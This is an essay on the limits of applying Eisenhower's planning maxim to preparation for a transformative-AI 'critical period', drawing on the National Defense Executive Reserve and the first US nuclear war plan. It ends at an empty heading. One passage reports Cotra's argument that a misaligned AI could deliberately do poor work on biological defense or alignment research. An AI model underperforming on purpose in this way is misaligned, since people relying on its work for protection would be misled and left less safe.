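# Limits of applying military planning lessons to an AI critical period

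## What Eisenhower's maxim claims and how an AI critical period differs from war

"Plans are worthless, but planning is everything" is a US Army saying that President Dwight D. Eisenhower made famous in 1957. Managers and emergency officials repeat it, as do people who want to prepare for a crisis they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause. The Army had unusual advantages in planning: officers trained for the work, rules tested in earlier wars, a clear chain of command, and an enemy whose forces they could count. People preparing for an AI crisis may have none of these. Whether the maxim applies to them depends on which benefits of planning remain after a plan fails, and how much of those benefits people can get without the Army's advantages.

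### The speech of November 1957

Eisenhower spoke on November 14, 1957, to the National Defense Executive Reserve, a group of civilians the government planned to call into federal service in a national emergency. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in October, and American Heritage's *Eisenhower's Farewell* recounts that a committee Eisenhower had appointed concluded that his tight defense budgets put the country at grave risk. The committee's chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, had briefed him on November 4, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). The day before he addressed the reservists, Eisenhower gave a broadcast on "Our Future Security", which the American Presidency Project lists among that month's speeches. The emergency people had in mind was presumably a Soviet attack.

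Eisenhower told the reservists a story that the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2015) reprinted at length in *Quote of the day from Ike*. Before the United States entered the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth, Kansas, set its problems on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. A group of reformers, whom he called "young Turks", thought it silly to train American officers on maps of Europe. They brought in maps of Leavenworth and of Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, places where an American army "just might fight a battle". About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

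Eisenhower drew from this what he called "the statement I heard long ago in the Army", in the wording that the Eisenhower Presidential Library preserves. He reasoned that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned. The first thing to do when it comes is to take the old plans off the shelf, throw them out of the window and start again. But people who have not been planning cannot start again, "intelligently at least". The reason to plan is to stay "steeped in the character of the problem" that one may someday have to solve.

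Eisenhower's story fits this argument less well than it seems to. It shows that sensible people forecast badly, since the reformers picked the likelier battlefield and were wrong within two years. But the joke works only because the maps mattered. If planning were everything, officers would have learned as much from maps of Gettysburg as from maps of Champagne, and the switch would have done them no harm. Eisenhower did not say how the officers who trained on the new maps performed in France, which would be the most useful thing to know.

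Eisenhower never claimed the saying as his own. Today in Science History notes that people usually credit him with the idea because they omit his introductory clause. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020) traces an earlier version to a 1950 letter in which Eisenhower quoted an unnamed soldier: "Peace-time plans are of no particular value, but peace-time planning is indispensable." That version is narrower and easier to defend, because it concerns plans people make before they know which war they will fight, not plans a commander writes the week before a landing. Winston Churchill had made a similar point about the best generals, who "arrive at the results of planning without being tied to plans". A British war correspondent wrote in 1877 that once fighting begins, plans are worthless and everything depends on the inspiration of the moment, without adding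 that planning is useful.

As president, Eisenhower did not treat plans as worthless. In a later address on reorganizing the armed forces, also collected by the American Presidency Project, he said that success in war required "one single basic scheme, under single direction", and he called this scheme the strategic plan.

### What planning can leave behind

The maxim is that plans are worthless when an emergency arrives, but that planning is still everything. These two claims need separate treatment. Here, a plan is a written statement of who will do what, and under which conditions. Planning is studying a future problem and preparing for it, whether or not anyone uses the resulting plan.

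The maxim's claim that plans are worthless is too strong if taken literally. A former military and city planner, who reposted Quote Investigator's history of the phrase on a planning blog, called it catchy but inaccurate. Armed forces keep contingency plans for nearly every conflict they can imagine, test them in exercises with allies and other parts of government, revise them, and return to them when a real crisis approaches. The planner wrote that going without a plan means "winging it". Eisenhower could have accepted most of this, because a plan that officers have revised repeatedly is partly a record of their planning.

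The positive half has the opposite trouble: it is hard to say what "everything" includes. Eisenhower named one thing, knowledge of the problem. There are at least four more, and the division into five is this reference's own, not his:

1. Knowledge of the problem. An officer who has worked exercises on a map of Champagne knows where the rivers are.
2. Working relationships. Two agencies that have run an exercise together know whom to telephone.
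3. Draft options. Half of a plan for evacuating one port will serve for evacuating another.
4. Resources and legal powers. A city has a warehouse of masks, and a statute lets an official open it.
5. Agreement on who decides. Everyone already accepts which official can order an evacuation.

These products of planning come apart in practice. Knowledge and relationships belong to particular people and leave when those people change jobs. A warehouse of masks, by contrast, helps people who never attended a planning meeting. (It also blurs Eisenhower's distinction a little, because filling the warehouse means carrying out part of a plan before the emergency.)

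Planning can also have no lasting effect. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Planning Helps*, grants that planning has its uses but suspects that people often do it to impress one another or to justify themselves. Courts often excuse a firm that had a plan to prevent some harm, even if the plan did not work, so the firm has a reason to have a plan but much less reason to learn from writing it. The planning scholar Nikhil Kaza (2018), in *Vain foresight*, disputes the premise that a plan realizes its potential only when somebody implements it. The two positions are compatible, because an unused plan may have been valuable or may have been only for show, and the only way to tell is to look for the lasting effects of making it.

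### Why a plan for the wrong conditions can still help

A mathematical version of the maxim shows where the maxim stops being true. Garcia Contreras, Ceberio and Kreinovich (2020), in *Plans Are Worthless but Planning Is Everything*, consider someone who must choose an action x in a situation a. A utility function u(x, a) measures how good the result is. Planning means finding the action x̃ with the highest utility in the expected situation ã. Then the situation shifts by some amount Δa.

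Ideally the decision-maker would now recompute the best action. But optimization is in general NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every large problem of this kind exactly in reasonable time, and people have little time in an emergency. The decision-maker must therefore either carry out x̃ anyway or adjust it by solving a set of linear equations, which is a quick way to calculate how the best action changes when conditions change slightly.

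The central step compares the utility lost by keeping the old plan, L₀, with the utility lost after a quick adjustment, L₁. Utility is almost flat near its peak, so a small error in the action reduces utility by an amount proportional to the square of the error. The old plan's error is roughly proportional to Δa, so L₀ grows as (Δa)². The quick adjustment cancels most of that error and leaves one proportional to (Δa)², so L₁ grows as (Δa)⁴. When Δa is small, (Δa)⁴ is much smaller than (Δa)².

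Suppose a town is planning how many rescue boats to send in a flood. It needs 20 at the forecast water level and 20 + 10d + d² if the water comes d feet higher. Its loss is the square of the difference between the number of boats it sends and the number it needs. The planners know from their study that near the forecast level, each extra foot calls for about ten more boats. They do not know about the d² term, so their adjusted plan is to send 20 + 10d boats.

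| Feet above forecast | Boats needed | Loss if the town sends 20 | Loss if the town sends 20 + 10d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 121 | 1 |
| 2 | 44 | 576 | 16 |
| 3 | 59 | 1,521 | 81 |
| 10 | 220 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

If the town can bear a loss of 100, the original plan is acceptable as long as the water stays within about eleven inches of the forecast. The adjusted plan is acceptable up to a little over three feet from the forecast, and beyond that neither is. Garcia Contreras and colleagues distinguish the same three ranges in general form. Eisenhower is right only in the middle range, where the original plan is unacceptable but the planning is valuable. There, knowing that a foot of water requires ten boats helps the town more than the number 20 does.

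The maxim holds for surprises of moderate size. Garcia Contreras and colleagues explicitly assume that the change is reasonably small. The calculation also assumes that utility varies smoothly, and that one decision-maker with settled aims faces no opponent who adapts to the choice. The same quantities must describe the situation before and after the change, so a flood that carries off the harbor and its boats can't be treated as just a larger value of d.

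The derivation excludes changes as large as those from transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Planning for such a change may still be useful, but an argument that covers only small surprises doesn't support it.

### The AI critical period

By 2021, alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, were discussing a "final crunch time", a last stretch of a few months to a few years in which most of the important work on the problem would happen. If that is right, much of the value of earlier work lies in preparing people for that stretch, for instance by having them learn the relevant subjects or getting them access to the newest systems. One worry was that, without advance agreement on who declares crunch time, people would spend too much of it arguing over whether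 it had begun.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined the start of the period more precisely in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on October 20, 2025. She said it starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company, or at all of them. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten years or more might then take a year or two, or six months. The period ends with superintelligence, AI so far beyond human ability that people may be unable to control it. Cotra spoke of six, twelve or eighteen months between the two points, and said she would much rather society took ten or twenty years.

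In this report, "AI critical period" means the months or years just before and during the arrival of transformative AI. Cotra hopes people will use that time chiefly to redirect AI labor from improving AI to protective work. She set out several assumptions behind this hope: the window has to exist, people have to notice that they are approaching it, and it has to last at least six months or so. If a system went from some threshold of generality to superintelligence within days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond. The window could also be useless if AI systems were excellent at AI research but poor at everything else.

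People disagree about how large AI's effects will be, as well as how long the window will last. Wiblin put the range of serious expectations for AI's peak effect on economic growth at from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000% a year or higher. War planners are often wrong about where an enemy will attack, but they rarely disagree a thousandfold about how big the event will be.

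Writers on AI mainly use Eisenhower's maxim to support planning, and they tend to leave out his advice to throw the plans out of the window. Alignment researchers who quote it usually want more plans. They argue that writing a plan forces people to think realistically about specific circumstances, whereas intending to gain time now and work out the rest later does not. On this view, if events overturn a plan, that is a reason to plan more. Advocates of more agile government also use the maxim to argue that officials who want to react quickly to AI need to design ways to do so beforehand.

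Other people in the field want a written plan. *What makes a good AI safety plan*, from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, asks for proposals that answer "who does what, when, how and why?" It judges most existing ones to be pretty bad because they are utopian, are vague or omit the hard parts. *Planning and Preparedness*, from a RAND center that studies the geopolitics of advanced AI, reports that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, best known for a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, has now written a plan too. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce, Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal rather than a prediction. It calls for roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development instead of a race.

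If plans for an AI crisis are worthless, most of this effort is justified only by its side effects. Those may be enough to justify it, but someone should check that they actually occur.

### Four differences from war

Armies have planning staffs, trained people who work full time preparing plans for those who will decide. Eisenhower trained for that work and graduated first in a class of 275 from the Leavenworth school, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eisenhower, Dwight D*. Much of the preparation for an AI critical period falls to people with other jobs, such as engineers, grantmakers and civil servants. This first threatens their knowledge of the problem, because staying steeped in a problem takes time, and more of it when the problem changes every few months. Cotra doubted, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, that a government office of ten or even fifty people could interpret the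 evidence of an intelligence explosion quickly and confidently enough to make others listen. Working relationships suffer too, since people who plan in their spare hours see little of one another. AI systems might eventually do the staff work. Cotra takes that possibility seriously, but she expects them to be weaker at policy design and negotiation than at software.

Armies also have doctrine, an organization's taught and shared rules for acting, which they revise after experience. Nobody has experience of transformative AI arriving, so planners can draft as many options as they like but have no way to tell which are good. Writing about Iraq, the former military planner said that in both major wars American forces planned heavily and fought well, but that the occupation went terribly. The planner blamed flaws in the planning, the execution or both. We would also expect this result if the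 forces had tested their rules for fighting much more thoroughly than their rules for governing a country, though a blogger's recollection is weak evidence for that.

An AI critical period also differs from war in who has command. Eisenhower wanted single direction, which a president can order, but no one has that authority over the companies and governments building or regulating advanced AI. Cotra bet that, at least early in the critical period, the few leading companies would be within a month of each other in capability, so any one that slowed down alone might lose its place. No one is in charge of raising the alarm either. She pictured that as a society-wide conversation, like the one about COVID, that no small group with formal authority could bring about alone. The product of planning at risk here is agreement on who decides, because a company can settle that question internally while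 it remains unresolved everywhere else.

A known enemy disrupts plans, but it also makes clear what to prepare for. Churchill complained that in battle "the other fellow interferes all the time", and the former planner found city plans more static and predictable than military ones because cities have no enemy out to destroy them. But generals can study an enemy's forces to work out what they need to buy, and legislators who fear that enemy will vote for the money and the emergency powers. In an AI critical period, the danger could be an accident, a criminal, a rival state or an AI system acting on its own, and a stockpile or a statute that suits one of these may do little about the others. The lack of a known enemy therefore makes resources and legal powers especially hard to prepare.

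Cotra argued that a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of the people using it, would have reasons to do poor work on biological defense or on improving human judgment, just as it would on alignment research. People who use AI to prepare their defenses could therefore be relying on an adversary without knowing it.

None of the four differences is absolute. Armies have fought in quarrelsome coalitions and with weapons nobody had used before, and civilians have handled emergencies without a commander, so history is still useful here. Real events seldom remove only one of the four advantages, but the historical cases, which come first, come fairly close. The National Defense Executive Reserve, Eisenhower's audience, prepared for war without a professional staff. The officers who wrote the first American nuclear war plan had trained staffs and a known enemy, but nobody had ever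 fought such a war. The response to Hurricane Katrina and the boat evacuation of Manhattan had no single commander, and officials in the 2008 financial crisis had no enemy to plan against.

AI cases involve several gaps at once, so they are easier to judge once the effects of each gap are clear. The first is a July 2026 security incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The others are AI companies' safety commitments, governments' response plans, and exercises that rehearse an AI crisis. The question for every case, historical or recent, is what the planning produced that was still useful when the plan failed or nobody used it.

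## Planning without a professional staff: the National Defense Executive Reserve

Eisenhower gave his 1957 speech to members of the National Defense Executive Reserve, who planned in their spare time. The reserve was 21 months old, and many of its members were business executives who had agreed to take senior government posts in an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, the reserve was modeled on the production boards of the two world wars. During those wars, corporate executives had joined the government, often for little or no pay, to organize industry for war. The reserve was meant to choose and train such people before the next war started.

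Eisenhower (1956), in *Executive Order 10660*, asked for reserve members from "various segments of the civilian economy and from government". The director of the Office of Defense Mobilization ran the program and set standards for recruitment and training. Departments the director designated could form units and pick their own members. The areas covered by later units included mines, electric power, emergency water supplies and military cargo shipping.

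Members' only role before an emergency was to train for the jobs they would take up in one. Eisenhower barred them from "acting or advising on any matter pending before any department or agency", and in exchange exempted their training from several conflict-of-interest laws. *Executive Order 11179* (1964) replaced Eisenhower's order but kept the ban almost word for word. It also limited members to three-year terms, which a department could renew, and required the program's director to approve each new member.

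The ban kept a steel executive from using a training program to shape steel policy. It also prevented members from working on current problems with the officials they were supposed to join in a crisis.

### The 1983 audit

In 1983, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a detailed account of the reserve, *National Defense Executive Reserve Program*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had been trying to revive the reserve since 1979 and wanted 10,000 members, but membership fell from 2,492 at the end of fiscal 1979 to 1,954 three years later. Only five of the 15 units were fully operational. The Departments of State, Justice, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services had no unit, and FEMA had no authority to make them form one.

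FEMA's national recruiting campaign in late 1982 drew as many as 2,000 responses. By February 1983 none of the applicants had joined the reserve, and some agency officials doubted that they had the right expertise. The agencies mostly recruited through acquaintances. Only the Bureau of Mines ran its own formal campaign, which brought in fewer than 20 people.

Three units held regular annual training. The Department of Transportation's unit ran ten regional meetings a year, each lasting two and a half days, but fewer than half the members came. Those who did worked through detailed emergency scenarios, which were presumably the reserve's closest equivalent to the map problems at Leavenworth. The Bureau of Mines scheduled its sessions, a few hours twice a year, to coincide with the meetings of the American Mining Congress. Nearly all its reservists attended those meetings, but about two-thirds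 of them skipped the training.

Most members had no specific job waiting for them. Only four units had told their members both where to report and what they would do there.

The program cost about $1.1 million in fiscal 1982, almost all of it for the salaries of agency staff. Members or their companies paid for their own travel. Set beside the list of working units, the agencies' own estimates show little connection between spending and readiness:

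| Agency | Estimated spending, fiscal 1982 | Units | Fully operational units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $450,000 | 3 | 0 |
| FEMA | $184,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Interior | $163,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Commerce | $125,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Transportation | $70,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Labor | $60,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Interstate Commerce Commission | $40,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Defense | $35,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Housing and Urban Development | None listed | 1 | 0 |

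The Department of Energy accounted for 40% of the money and offered its reservists no training. The Department of Transportation spent less than a sixth as much and held its ten meetings. At the Interstate Commerce Commission, only the Philadelphia region had any training, where an enthusiastic coordinator had organized his own program. An agency's spending on staff seems to have mattered less than whether someone there treated the reserve as part of the job.

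GAO warned that poor records could badly hurt the government's ability to call up the reserve. FEMA's central database listed 242 reservists for the Department of Transportation, whose own files listed 435. Entries often lacked a member's location, skills or current status. Only FEMA stored its records in a way that might survive a nuclear war, and those records were inaccurate.

### Whether anyone ever used it

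Probably nobody has ever activated the reserve. The 1983 audit and the later histories record no activation, although none states outright that there never was one. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, written for the Hudson Institute think tank, Schadlow says the reserve has been dormant for decades.

The COVID-19 pandemic was an obvious occasion to use the National Defense Executive Reserve, but no federal agency had a unit to call up when Brown (2020) examined the government's options that April in *The Defense Production Act and the Failure to Prepare for Catastrophic Incidents*. Outside experts were helping through an improvised "shadow" task force. Brown argued that the Department of Health and Human Services could have had specialists in testing, vaccines and medical manufacturing working in a preplanned organization from the first signs of trouble. The department was on the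 1983 list of those without a unit, and it still had none in 2020. Nobody can say how much a unit would have helped, and Brown, who worked on catastrophic risks for the Future of Life Institute, was arguing for more preparation of this kind.

The Defense Department still kept its rules for a reserve up to date. *DoD Instruction 1100.06 National Defense Executive Reserve* (2021) provides for annual training if there is money for it. Members need a security clearance before they join and must disclose their finances. They may keep drawing a salary from their private employer while they serve. They are limited to advising the full-time officials who make policy, a smaller role than the executive posts Eisenhower had in mind.

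The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, is recruiting members. Its page *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)* describes senior civilians "on call" to provide expertise and rapid support in an emergency, and invites experts to express interest by email.

A more ambitious draft bill by an Iowa congressman, *To establish a National Defense Executive Reserve, and for other purposes* (Nunn, 2025), would require units in the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security. Only the president could activate them, in a declared national emergency and after stating publicly that it was necessary. The bill addresses several weaknesses that GAO had found. It provides for pay and travel costs, protects members' regular jobs while they serve, and calls for permanent employees to manage each unit. Yet one of its stated purposes is to expand the government's emergency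 capacity without a dramatic increase in full-time staff, so it is still partly an attempt to get the benefits of a professional staff for less money.

### Part-time planners and military staffs

Reservists got far less practice than military officers. A Transportation reservist who attended a whole regional meeting got two and a half days of exercises a year. Eisenhower spent most of a year at Leavenworth, and officers who went on to staff jobs then planned as their regular job.

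Military reservists are a closer comparison, since they have civilian jobs too. They were also seldom used during the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Personnel Issues* (2018) counts four involuntary federal activations between 1945 and 1989. But the military reserves remained large organizations, so disuse alone doesn't explain what happened to the executive reserve. The government pays military reservists to train, typically for one weekend a month and two weeks a year. They mostly train to fight or to support fighting, though, so this comparison concerns readiness more than planning.

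Turnover probably matters less than it first appears, because a three-year term is about as long as an officer usually spends in one post. But a staff officer's post remains after he or she leaves, and a successor has to learn its files. The government might lose a departing executive reservist's expertise without noticing, given the state of the records.

The hardest gap to close is the lack of access to decision-makers. Staff officers work on their commander's current problems every day, so the commander learns whose judgment to trust. The ban on pending matters kept reservists from having that kind of contact, and more training days would not have provided it.

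Part-time planners do have the advantage that their employers pay to keep their industry knowledge current. A mining executive who never attends a training session still knows more about mines than most officials do, but forgets, or never learns, how the government works in an emergency.

### What decays without upkeep

Working relationships were probably the first product of planning to be lost. They depended on a few days of meetings a year, which many members missed. Legal powers lasted longest. The clause that authorizes the reserve was still in force decades after the units ended, and the Department of War is now recruiting under it.

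The clause is part of the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that lets a president steer private industry toward national defense. Most powers under the Act expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* reports at least two lapses in the past 40 years, including one from October 1990 to August 1991 that covered the whole of the Gulf War.

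A power that officials never practice using is also less useful when they need it. Dodge (2024), in *Revitalizing the Defense Production Act Committee*, compared how often departments used the Act in 2020 to put government orders ahead of other customers'. The Defense Department did so more than 300,000 times, and Health and Human Services only 34 times, during a pandemic. Much of the gap reflects how much the military buys, but the health department later turned to Defense for help building its own capacity, which suggests it had also lacked the skill.

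Draft options remain on file but become outdated. Brown found that FEMA had not substantially updated its rule on voluntary agreements since 1981. These agreements let competing companies cooperate in an emergency. The Department of Health and Human Services finished a rule on priority orders in 2015, but told Congress four years later that the rule was still a draft.

An agreement on who decides can remain in place on paper while the people involved become steadily more junior. In 2009 Congress created a committee of Cabinet members to coordinate use of the Act. Dodge recounts that the president made the secretary of homeland security its chair, and the secretary passed the job to the head of FEMA. No president appointed the executive director the law called for, so FEMA deputies managed the committee.

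The reserve's experience was roughly the reverse of Eisenhower's maxim. The orders and the statute survived, but the experience of planning was lost with the people who had it. The maxim assumes that the people who planned will still be around when the emergency comes, which an army can usually ensure because it employs them.

### A reserve of AI experts

The case for such a reserve is that an AI crisis would require far more specialists than a government can employ in ordinary times. Cotra thought even an office of fifty might be too small to raise the alarm, and a reserve could add several hundred people who already understand the technology. Officials could also complete slow steps such as clearances, contracts and financial disclosure before the emergency. Brown urged agencies to form new units and named AI among the technologies that could be more dangerous than nuclear technology.

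The 2026 bill to renew the Act comes closer to addressing AI than the earlier plans, but it has a different purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, reserve units would report on how government and industry could use new technologies to save resources and fill supply gaps. The reports would go to a subcommittee that considers AI among other fields. This work would not require a unit to prepare for an AI system that people cannot control.

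Conflicts of interest would be worse than in the original reserve. The United States had many mining companies, and few emergency decisions would have determined whether one of them survived. People who know the most advanced AI systems well tend to work for a handful of companies, and the decision in a crisis might be whether to shut down one company's system. An employee who owns shares in that company, or in its closest rival, is badly placed to advise on this, even if they disclose the shares. Nunn sensibly proposes that the government set its controls before any activation, but the draft leaves most of the details to later rules.

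Choosing reservists who have left the AI companies would reduce conflicts of interest, but their skills may be out of date within months, and one training session a year will not keep them current. The people with the most recent knowledge therefore tend to have the worst conflicts. Academics and independent testers may be a reasonable compromise if companies give them regular access to new systems.

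Companies may refuse to cooperate because none will want a competitor's employee to inspect an unreleased model. Voluntary agreements under the Act give cooperating companies a defense against antitrust suits, but they don't remove this concern. Secrecy is also a problem for the government, which has to trust reservists with classified information. Nunn leaves open whether reservists would get clearances before activation or only after it.

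Schadlow also reports the objection that the Defense Department may not need a reserve because it can already bring in outsiders through temporary appointments. The objection is fair about hiring, but temporary appointments don't help with preparation, because people who arrive after a crisis begins have not trained together. The main temporary category also covers only people who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year, and an AI critical period could easily last longer.

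The old ban on advising about pending matters would be the most harmful restriction. In a war or a pandemic, officials can usually tell that the emergency has started and call up the experts. With AI, whether an emergency has started may be the question on which officials most need advice, and reservists who may not advise until they are activated cannot help answer it. A government that wants their judgment earlier will have to employ some of them full time and use a reserve to add more later.

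## Planning without experience: the first American nuclear war plan

The officers who wrote the first American nuclear war plan worked at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers. Unlike Eisenhower's reservists, they had a single director, a named enemy, and a president who had settled which service would lead. But nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. They had been used only against Japan, which had none.

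The text of the plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal 1962 (SIOP-62), is still secret. Outsiders know about it mainly from briefings, cables and official histories. The National Security Archive, a private research group, obtained many of these through years of requests and appeals.

### How the staff built the plan

In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the regional commanders each had nuclear weapons and their own targets. According to *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President John F. Kennedy, SAC planned only about half of the firmly scheduled strikes in March 1960. More than one commander often had an interest in the same target.

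Eisenhower first had to choose what kinds of targets to destroy. A secret study compared attacks on military targets, attacks on cities and industry, and an "optimum mix" of both, and concluded that the United States could prevail only with the mix. His science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, noted in his diary that prevailing meant killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. Eisenhower had objected to "100 per cent pulverization" in 1958, but in February 1960 he approved the mix as a basis for planning.

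In August he put General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, in charge of a joint staff with officers from all the services. The staff had about four months to write the plan. One argument for giving SAC the job was its computers, but a Navy inquiry that October found that SAC used them for less than 5% of the targeting work.

The staff started with the Bombing Encyclopedia, a list of more than 80,000 potential targets, and cut it to 3,729 installations it considered essential to attack. Many of these were close enough together for one weapon to destroy several, so the staff grouped them under 1,060 aim points. About 800 of the aim points were military and about 151 were urban or industrial. Counts vary a little between documents because the plan kept changing. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) gives 1,043 aim points, of which 706 were in the Soviet Union.

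The next step was to set the damage required at each target. The released policy paper gives the figures, but censors removed the kinds of target they applied to. According to the National Security Archive's reconstruction, the requirements were probably a 90% chance of severe damage to nuclear forces, a 90% chance of moderate damage to military and government headquarters, and a 90% chance of destroying half the industrial floor space in the cities. The staff also needed at least a 75% chance that a weapon would reach each release point, and in practice the average was 85%.

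Bombers crash and missiles fail, so the staff met these requirements by assigning several weapons to one aim point. Suppose each weapon has a chance p of destroying its target, and one weapon's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach a required chance A, the planner therefore needs

n = ln(1 − A) / ln(1 − p).

Each equal increase in certainty requires a larger addition to the force than the last. In February 1961, Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, that lowering the required certainty from 90% to 70% would halve the force needed, and raising it to 99% would double it. The formula gives almost exactly his figures for any value of p.

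But the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer 90% to 70%. In an ordinary war, commanders learn what level they need by bombing some bridges and seeing how many they have to bomb again. Without that check, planners tended to err on the safe side. General Nathan Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had argued that they should, because prevailing was so important.

McNamara asked how many weapons the staff's rules would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three, each of 80 kilotons, though a single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed Nagasaki.

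Finally, the staff scheduled every flight. The first weapons would destroy air defenses at the edge of enemy territory to open corridors for the bombers behind them, a method the briefing called "bomb as you go". The staff gave each crew a time over its target so that no crew would fly into another's explosion. Burr suggests that the plan was essentially a stack of sheets listing these times.

The United States would have launched more than 3,200 nuclear weapons if all of them had been ready. The writer Fred Kaplan read Navy files on the plan in 1981, before the Navy closed them again, and found an estimate that 285 million Russians and Chinese would be killed. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives a lower total, with 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles killed. These estimates were probably too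 low because the planners counted blast damage but largely ignored the fires.

### What a president could choose

Kennedy's briefers described 14 options, which differed in how long the forces had to prepare rather than in what they would attack or why. Option 1 was for 15 minutes' warning, when 1,004 bombers and missiles could leave at once with 1,685 weapons. Option 14 was for at least 14 hours' warning and used 2,244 bombers and missiles with 3,267 weapons. A president could order either option in retaliation or preemptively.

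He could spare the Soviet Union's European allies, except for their air defenses, and could in principle forbid direct attacks on cities. But the Joint Chiefs warned of "grave risks" in executing only part of a plan "designed for execution as a whole", because each wave of bombers depended on the damage done by the wave before. Once the order had gone out, nobody had an effective way to rework the plan quickly.

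The Joint Chiefs had serious reasons for this rigidity. They expected a Soviet attack to wreck communications, and thought commanders would then need a simple plan. They also doubted that the Soviets could distinguish an attack on 800 military targets, many of them near cities, from an attack on everything.

Eisenhower was also partly responsible. In August 1960 he had insisted that the services plan the first strike on a "completely integrated basis", with every attack "firmly laid on", which meant that nobody could easily change the plan. Three years earlier, he had told the reservists to throw their plans out of the window.

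### Kistiakowsky's inspection and the commanders' objections

Kistiakowsky went to SAC headquarters in November 1960 with an assistant and the CIA's head of scientific intelligence. Power cooperated only because Eisenhower had signed a letter giving Kistiakowsky roughly the authority of the secretary of defense.

Kistiakowsky's report was less critical than its reputation suggests. He called SIOP-62 the best plan anyone could expect in the circumstances and recommended putting it into effect. But he thought the damage rules produced overkill and unjustified demands for more weapons. He questioned assigning five weapons to a Soviet nuclear base in a retaliatory strike, presumably because the bombers there would already have left. He also thought the alert force alone would do so much damage in a preemptive attack that sending the rest might be unnecessary.

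Eisenhower later told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The historian David Rosenberg found the remark in a record of the aide's telephone call, but that record was missing from the Navy's archive by 1997. Eisenhower wanted to cut the plan down to what deterrence required, but he had only weeks left in office. The Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary approved SIOP-62 in early December, and it took effect the following April.

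The best-known objection came from General David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps. In Kaplan's account, which rests on interviews, Shoup saw a chart showing that tens of millions of Chinese would die and asked whether the plan had an option to leave China out if China wasn't fighting. Power replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan that killed millions of Chinese when it wasn't their war was not a good plan. He later argued in writing that the single target list departed from a policy Eisenhower had approved in 1959, under which the United States would attack China only "as necessary".

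Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that the staff counted a weapon that missed its target as doing no damage, though "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, worried about fallout on his own troops and allies. Burr reports that radiation from the strikes would indeed have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own limits. General George Decker of the Army thought the staff had found a use for every available weapon instead of asking what the attack was meant to achieve.

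These men also had interests at stake. The Navy was building missile submarines and didn't want SAC to control them, and Burke privately compared the Air Force's methods in Pentagon power struggles to those of the Communists. Admiral Roy Johnson, who became Power's deputy in 1962, said long afterwards that overkill built up SAC's prestige and budget. No war came to show who was right about the damage, so the side with more power in the Pentagon largely won.

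### Whether the plan was for show

The sociologist Lee Clarke offered a general explanation for bad plans of this kind in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argued that organizations often write plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control. He called these plans "fantasy documents" because they serve mainly to persuade the public, regulators and often the planners themselves that somebody has the danger under control. Planners make them believable by likening the unfamiliar event to a familiar one. Clarke did not think this usually involved lying.

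Civil defence was one of his examples. American officials proposed to evacuate cities before a nuclear attack and cited successful evacuations before hurricanes and floods. But hurricane evacuees can generally rely on help from an undamaged country and expect to go home within days or weeks. After a nuclear war, there might be no such country to help them. The comparison made the plan sound tested, although nobody had tested an evacuation under those conditions.

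SIOP-62 seems at first to fit this argument badly. The plan was too secret to reassure the public, and its planners even created a special classification category for it. It was also operational, unlike the evacuation plans, since crews were on alert with assigned targets.

Robin Hanson's suspicion that planning is often for show fits better. The plan's audience included the government officials who decided how many bombers and missiles to buy. Every increase in the required certainty increased the number of weapons needed. Rosenberg thought Eisenhower had come to see the SIOP as a possible engine for "generating escalating force requirements". Power's staff may have set the rules to get more bombers, but frightened people with no evidence might have chosen the same rules, and it isn't clear from the documents which motive they had.

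Hanson also argues in *How Planning Helps* that even a plan that predicts nothing can show people which quantities to watch, so that they learn more from trial and error. But SAC had no trials of nuclear war to learn from, and its planners watched the wrong quantity when they measured damage by blast alone. They did have some experience of fire damage, from Hiroshima and from the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, which Power himself had led.

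### Whether war games can replace experience

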